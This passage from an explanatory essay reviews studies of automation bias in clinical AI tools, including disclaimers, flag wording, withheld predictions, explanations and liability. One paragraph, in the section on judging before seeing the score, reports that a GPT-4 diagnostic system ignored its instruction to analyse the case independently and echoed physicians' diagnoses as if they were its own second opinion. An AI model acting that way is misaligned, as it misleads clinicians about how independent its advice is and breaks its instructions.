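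The general warning cut errors by about 13 percentage points in one experiment and by 3 in a near-exact repeat, so a health system shouldn't rely on it. In the repeat, another group, working without AI, got only 4 percent of the same samples wrong, so the warning prevented few of the errors caused by the wrong advice. Vicente and Matute also conclude that stating the error rate works better than stating the accuracy, but the difference between 13 and 20 percent could easily be due to chance.

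The warnings didn't make people perform worse on samples where the AI was right. This is weak reassurance, because the task was so easy that people hardly needed the AI, and ignoring its correct advice would have done little harm.

A disclaimer can also state who is responsible. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, randomly divided 96 physicians in China into four equal groups. Everyone diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from ChatGPT, and could then revise any answer that differed from it. Physicians told they carried full responsibility got 59.6 percent of cases right, compared with 59.2 percent in a control group that received no such statement. With 24 people in each group, the study can't rule out an effect of up to about 9 percentage points in either direction.

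Another group got a reminder about responsibility only when their diagnosis differed from the AI's, and got 71.7 percent right. These physicians agreed with the AI and changed their answers more often than the control group did. They may have improved by accepting more good advice, in which case the reminder reduced under-reliance rather than automation bias. The main results don't separate cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong, so they can't show whether this happened.

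There is even less evidence on training. All the physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had completed AI training, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice would have harmed untrained physicians' diagnostic reasoning more.

The same team later tested a more specific approach in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They gave 72 trained physicians six written cases and let them consult ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, plus a numeric rating and a red, yellow or green light for each recommendation, based on the average judgment of three other language models. Qazi and colleagues found that this group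 scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9.

The stated accuracy is a general statement, like most explicit limits, whereas the colored light gives the physician new information about the case at hand. The trial introduced both together, so it is unclear how much each contributed, but the light seems more likely to have caused the effect because general statements achieved little elsewhere.

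### A flag or an instruction

Of the four limits, the one on wording has the best evidence. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports an online experiment with 438 clinicians and 516 other people. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to an invented crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The researchers told participants to call the police only if the man might turn violent. They randomly varied whether a summary described him as African-American or Caucasian, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

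Some participants had no AI advice. The others got advice from a language model that was either unbiased or deliberately trained, using only 2,000 short example sentences, to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. The advice was either prescriptive, with an instruction such as "our model thinks you should call for police help", or descriptive, with the flag "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence".

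Without AI, the man's race and religion made no detectable difference to clinicians' choices. With biased instructions, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for Caucasian men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary didn't mention. With biased flags, neither difference was detectable.

Adam and colleagues also measured how much a suggestion to call the police changed clinicians' odds of calling. In the table, 1 means no change.

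| | Unbiased model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 2.74 | 2.82 |
| Flag | 1.57 | 0.87 |

Suppose a clinician would otherwise call the police in 30 percent of cases. An odds ratio of 2.82 would raise that to about 55 percent, 1.57 would raise it to about 40 percent, and 0.87 would lower it to about 27 percent. Clinicians readily followed the biased model when it gave instructions but did not follow it when it only raised flags.

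This result supports the third premise, with some reservations. Participants who got instructions received one for every call, while participants who got flags saw nothing when the model favored medical help. This difference, rather than the wording, may explain some of the flags' weaker influence. Choosing between an ambulance and the police is also not a typical clinical decision, and the experiment measured whether people followed the model, not how many calls they got right.

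The philosophy paper *Owning Decisions* points out that descriptive wording is not neutral either. Someone at the health system decided that heart-failure admissions were worth predicting and that 8 percent was high enough to mention. A nurse who sees the flag accepts both judgments without noticing.

The experiment suggests that the wording of a risk flag should depend on how much harm a wrong step could do. A flag can instruct staff to "call to confirm and offer transport" because a needless call takes only a minute. It should not tell the nurse to "book a heart scan", because staff would probably follow that instruction about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right.

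### Withholding the output

Software could mislead clinicians less often by hiding the predictions most likely to be wrong. It can often estimate the reliability of each prediction, so it could show only the more reliable ones and leave the other cases to the clinician. Researchers call this selective prediction. They had usually evaluated it without observing clinicians, assuming that a clinician who gets no prediction decides exactly as if the software didn't exist.

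Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. The cases came from real hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, a severe breathing problem that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease can cause, alone or together. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The AI scored each patient from 0 to 100 for each of the three conditions. One group saw every score. For the other group, the software replaced the wrong scores with the message "the model defers to you". To imitate an imperfect filter, it also hid some correct scores, which made up about 11 percent of those withheld.

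The results below are for the conditions where the software's score was wrong or withheld.

| | No AI | Wrong score shown | Score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Conditions present but untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Conditions absent but treated | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong scores eliminated almost all of the overtreatment they had caused but none of the undertreatment. Clinicians left 42 percent of the conditions untreated when the software deferred to them, compared with 31 percent when they worked alone. Overall accuracy regained 5 of the 12 points it had lost because of the wrong scores.

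These misses are a problem for the second and third premises. Before any scores were withheld, the clinicians had to tick a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that they should make their own assessment, which is about as clearly as a limit can be stated. Either many of them ticked the box without taking in what it said, or they understood it and the missing score still influenced them. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have focused on the conditions for which the software showed a score.

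The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may explain some of the extra misses. The effect was also much smaller in clinicians who had used decision support before. Their miss rate was 2 points higher with AI than when working alone, compared with 13 points higher for newcomers. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced clinicians also differed in age, sex and profession, but it gives some hope that people learn what a blank means.

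The study's design favored withholding in one respect, because the researchers knew the right answers and could hide every wrong score. Real software can only estimate which of its predictions are wrong.

This study is more relevant to risk flags than its hospital setting suggests, because many patients in a population have no score. If the heart-failure software can't score a patient because the records are incomplete, the patient doesn't appear on the list, and a nurse is likely to take the absence as a sign of low risk. The overdose score shows missing data as 000, which is easy to misread in the same way. A health system should put unscored patients on a separate list that somebody reviews by hand.

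### Judging before seeing the score

A clinician who has already committed to an answer can compare it with the software's. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters if physicians answer before or after seeing the AI's opinion. They gave 70 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 customized for diagnosis. In one group, the AI gave its opinion first. In the other, physicians first wrote down their diagnoses and next steps, then saw the AI's analysis and a comparison of the two, and could revise their answers.

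Physicians who saw the AI's input first scored 85 percent. Those who answered on their own first scored 75 percent before seeing the AI's input and 82 percent afterward. The 3-point gap between the groups' final scores could be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points. On the part of the score that covered the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher.

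The trial didn't test automation bias, so its result doesn't show that judging first fails to reduce it. The AI's advice contained no planted errors and scored 87 to 90 percent by itself, so physicians usually did better by deferring to it. Testing whether judging first protects against bad advice would require a trial that deliberately includes some.

The AI's second opinion was also less independent than it appeared. In a sample of cases where physicians went first, all three of their initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list 48 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when the AI hadn't seen them. The software was instructed to analyze the case before considering the physician's answers, but evidently didn't. A physician who takes such agreement as confirmation is partly relying on the AI's repetition of their own diagnoses.

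Everett and colleagues reminded all participants that the AI's output could contain errors or gaps. Among physicians who made their own judgment first, seeing the AI's analysis still lowered the score for diagnosis and next steps in 12 cases and raised it in 52.

Other research suggests the opposite about order. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes a study in which people deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it first. Physicians did too, particularly when the recommendation came with a written explanation. The two findings are compatible because seeing the AI's answer first makes people follow it more, which helps when the answer is good and hurts when it is bad.

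Wrong advice can still sway clinicians who judge first, though. The general practitioners in Goddard's study all chose a prescription before they saw any advice, yet they abandoned about a third of their right answers when the advice was wrong.

Outreach nurses can't decide whom to phone before seeing the AI's list, because the list exists to save them from reading 100,000 charts. They could still read the chart, talk to the patient and choose the next step before opening the score. They would know that everyone on the list had scored at least 8 percent, but the health system could hide this by adding a few unflagged patients at random. Each extra call would take about half an hour, but the calls would also show how often unflagged patients have symptoms that need attention.

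### Explanations did not rescue clinicians

FDA's fourth condition for decision support is that a professional can independently review the basis for the software's recommendation. The hope is that professionals who can see the reasons for a recommendation will notice when those reasons are bad.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in an earlier study, published in *JAMA* in 2023. Hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states diagnosed written cases of acute respiratory failure. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. In three of the six AI-assisted cases, the predictions came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased.

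Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports that clinicians were right 73 percent of the time on their own. Predictions from an unbiased model raised their accuracy by 2.9 points, or 4.4 points with explanations. Predictions from a biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, to 61.7 percent. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that accuracy was 63.9 percent when the biased model's predictions came with explanations, a small improvement that could have been due to chance. Even if the improvement was real, it recovered only about a fifth of the lost accuracy.

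Other studies of explanations have had mixed results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a review, describes 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy in reading brain scans rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent with AI. Their accuracy rose only slightly more, to 88.5 percent, when the software also highlighted what it had relied on. Explanations can also make wrong answers more harmful. In an experiment with lay participants that Digital Health Insights describes, wrong answers reduced accuracy by 14.6 percent when shown alone and by 21.1 percent with a written explanation.

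The format of an AI answer seems to matter. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* randomly assigned 101 physicians to work without AI or with one of three styles of AI answer. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports that step-by-step reasoning worked best, while a list of possible diagnoses made physicians more likely to follow wrong suggestions. This is a slight problem for FDA's approach, under which a list of options is easier to keep outside device law than a single answer.

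Explanations of a risk flag may do better than these results imply if they point to something a nurse can check. For example, a nurse can check "two emergency visits in the past six months" against the chart, whereas a highlighted patch on an X-ray mostly restates the prediction.

### When caution costs more than it saves

The fourth premise is the easiest to forget, because people notice the wrong advice that a limit blocks more readily than the good advice it also blocks. Take the earlier example of the nurse with 100 charts, where the software caused 12 helpful switches and 5 harmful ones. Suppose a limit cuts the harmful switches by a share *h* and the helpful ones by a share *g*. The change in the number of right decisions is:

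5*h* − 12*g*

The limit improves the nurse's decisions only if the share of helpful switches it prevents (*g*) is less than about 0.42 times the share of harmful switches it prevents (*h*). For example, if it prevents half the harmful switches, it must prevent less than about a fifth of the helpful ones.

A general disclaimer is likely to do poorly here because it contains no information about which advice is wrong. If it made the nurse uniformly more skeptical, *h* and *g* would be equal. A 20 percent cut in both would prevent one harmful switch and lose 2.4 helpful ones. A health system that wants general skepticism from its staff is implying that the tool does more harm than good, in which case it should consider switching the tool off.

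This problem has two possible solutions. One is to help staff tell good advice from bad, as the colored lights in the trial by Qazi and colleagues did, so that *h* rises faster than *g*. The other is to aim limits at errors that do much more harm than a missed benefit. If a harmful switch does more than 2.4 times as much damage as a helpful one does good, even uniform skepticism has a net benefit. A flag that leads to a phone call falls far below that threshold, but one that could put a false diagnosis in a patient's permanent record, or lead a pharmacist to refuse a long-term medication, may well exceed it.

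In Adam and colleagues' experiment, flags eliminated clinicians' tendency to follow the biased model and reduced their tendency to follow the unbiased one by somewhat more than half, measured in log odds. If the nurse's switches changed by the same proportions, all 5 harmful switches would disappear along with 6 or 7 of the 12 helpful ones, leaving slightly fewer right decisions overall. The comparison is loose, since calling the police is very different from offering a clinic visit, and a model biased against particular groups does harm that a count of right answers doesn't fully capture. But it shows that even the most successful limit may reduce the number of right decisions when the software is good.

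### Do limits mostly protect the institution?

A cynic will say that explicit limits exist to protect vendors and hospitals from liability. When a patient is harmed, the vendor can point to "not a diagnosis", the hospital can point to "does not replace clinical judgment", and the nurse who had four minutes to read the chart takes the blame.

The evidence partly supports a cynical view of explicit limits. Liu and Wu found no gain in accuracy from telling physicians that they carried full responsibility, so a statement that only assigns blame probably does nothing for patients. Physicians told that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers did no better. Their accuracy was 49.6 percent, about 10 points below the control group's, though that gap could be due to chance. Their confidence also matched their actual accuracy much less closely.

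Jabbour and colleagues' *JAMA* study also shows why it is unfair to rely on clinicians to catch a biased model's errors. Hundreds of hospital clinicians couldn't do so reliably even when given an explanation, and an outreach nurse won't either. The health system chose the model and has the data to test it, so it should answer for errors that staff can't see.

A limit can also bind the institution, which is the reply to the cynic. The purpose statement for the heart-failure score bars managers from disciplining a nurse over a flag, names two owners, and requires the health system to switch the software off under stated conditions. It also commits the health system to about 1,000 hours of nursing time a year. One way to judge a limit is by what it requires of the organization that wrote it. An instruction to "use clinical judgment" requires nothing of the organization unless someone also provides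 the time to use it.

### Do staff ignore a cautious flag?

A flag that only appears in the chart often has no effect. Neurologists at Vanderbilt rarely acted on the version of the suicide-risk alert that didn't interrupt them. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, a review from October 2026, describes a trial of software that searches health records for signs of undiagnosed dementia. With the flag alone, 10.3 percent of patients got a new dementia diagnosis, compared with 12.4 percent under usual care, and patients in the flag group were no more likely to have a diagnostic assessment than those under usual care. When clinics combined the flag with a questionnaire for patients, 15.4 percent got a new diagnosis.

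Cautious wording need not make a weak flag less effective. The dementia flag succeeded when the clinics added a definite next step that produced new information about the patient, not by becoming more assertive. A health system can likewise be firm about the next step while being cautious about what the flag means. For example, a flag could read, "Phone this patient by Friday and ask about breathlessness. This is not a diagnosis." The nurse then has a clear task, and only the patient's answers can justify further action.

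Some loss is still likely, because clinicians followed even the unbiased model much less when it raised flags. The health system can watch for this by counting the flagged patients nobody has phoned. If that number rises after the wording changes, the cautious wording is reducing calls.

### What if the software judges better than clinicians?

The most serious objection is that limits keep people in charge of decisions that AI now makes better. This is increasingly true of written diagnostic cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians scored a median of 76 percent with a language model and 74 percent without one, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided physicians. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians using a better-designed system came close to the AI's score but didn't beat it. That system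 used GPT-4, and current models are far stronger.

Treatment planning shows a similar gap. For *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,250 treatment plans from 250 physicians at 98 Chinese institutions. Expert panels had set out what an acceptable plan for each case should contain. Physicians averaged 53 points out of 100 unaided and 66 with an AI system's help. The AI's own plans, in the same format, were shorter and scored 19 points higher than those of the physicians it had helped.

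Physicians may lose accuracy by trusting the software too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a study of 227 radiologists by Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard. The AI ranked chest X-rays more accurately than 78 percent of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions didn't improve their average accuracy, because they gave the predictions too little weight. A disclaimer would presumably have made this worse. If software alone were right in 90 cases out of 100 and physicians using it were right in 85, a rule that physicians must decide would lead to five more wrong decisions for every 100 patients, some of them fatal.

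The objection is strong for tools like these but much weaker for population flags. A written case already contains the history, examination and test results that a clinician collected, but nobody has collected them for the retired bus driver. A more accurate heart-failure score would help the nurses choose whom to phone, but it would still come from old records and couldn't show whether the driver's ankles are swollen this morning.

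High scores on written cases are an incomplete guide, even for diagnosis and treatment. The lung-cancer score measured how fully a written plan met the experts' requirements, not how long patients lived, and several of the paper's authors work for the system's developer. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis, found that clinicians with AI did not consistently outperform AI alone, but it describes the evidence as highly uncertain and calls for trials in real clinics.

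Where such trials show that software decides better alone, a health system should change the tool's purpose. It could start with a narrow group of patients, as Utah did with acne, and compare the outcomes with those of clinicians deciding themselves. Until then, it should treat "advisory only" as a choice with its own drawbacks, and measure them. A tool's written limits should expire or come up for review on a fixed date, so that they don't stay in place by default after the model improves.

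Rajpurkar proposes that AI read the X-rays it is confident about and that clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's prediction only when they are unsure. This could capture much of the benefit, but it would leave clinicians with the kind of case that Jabbour and colleagues studied, in which they know that the software has abstained. A hospital that tries this should check whether clinicians miss more disease in those cases.
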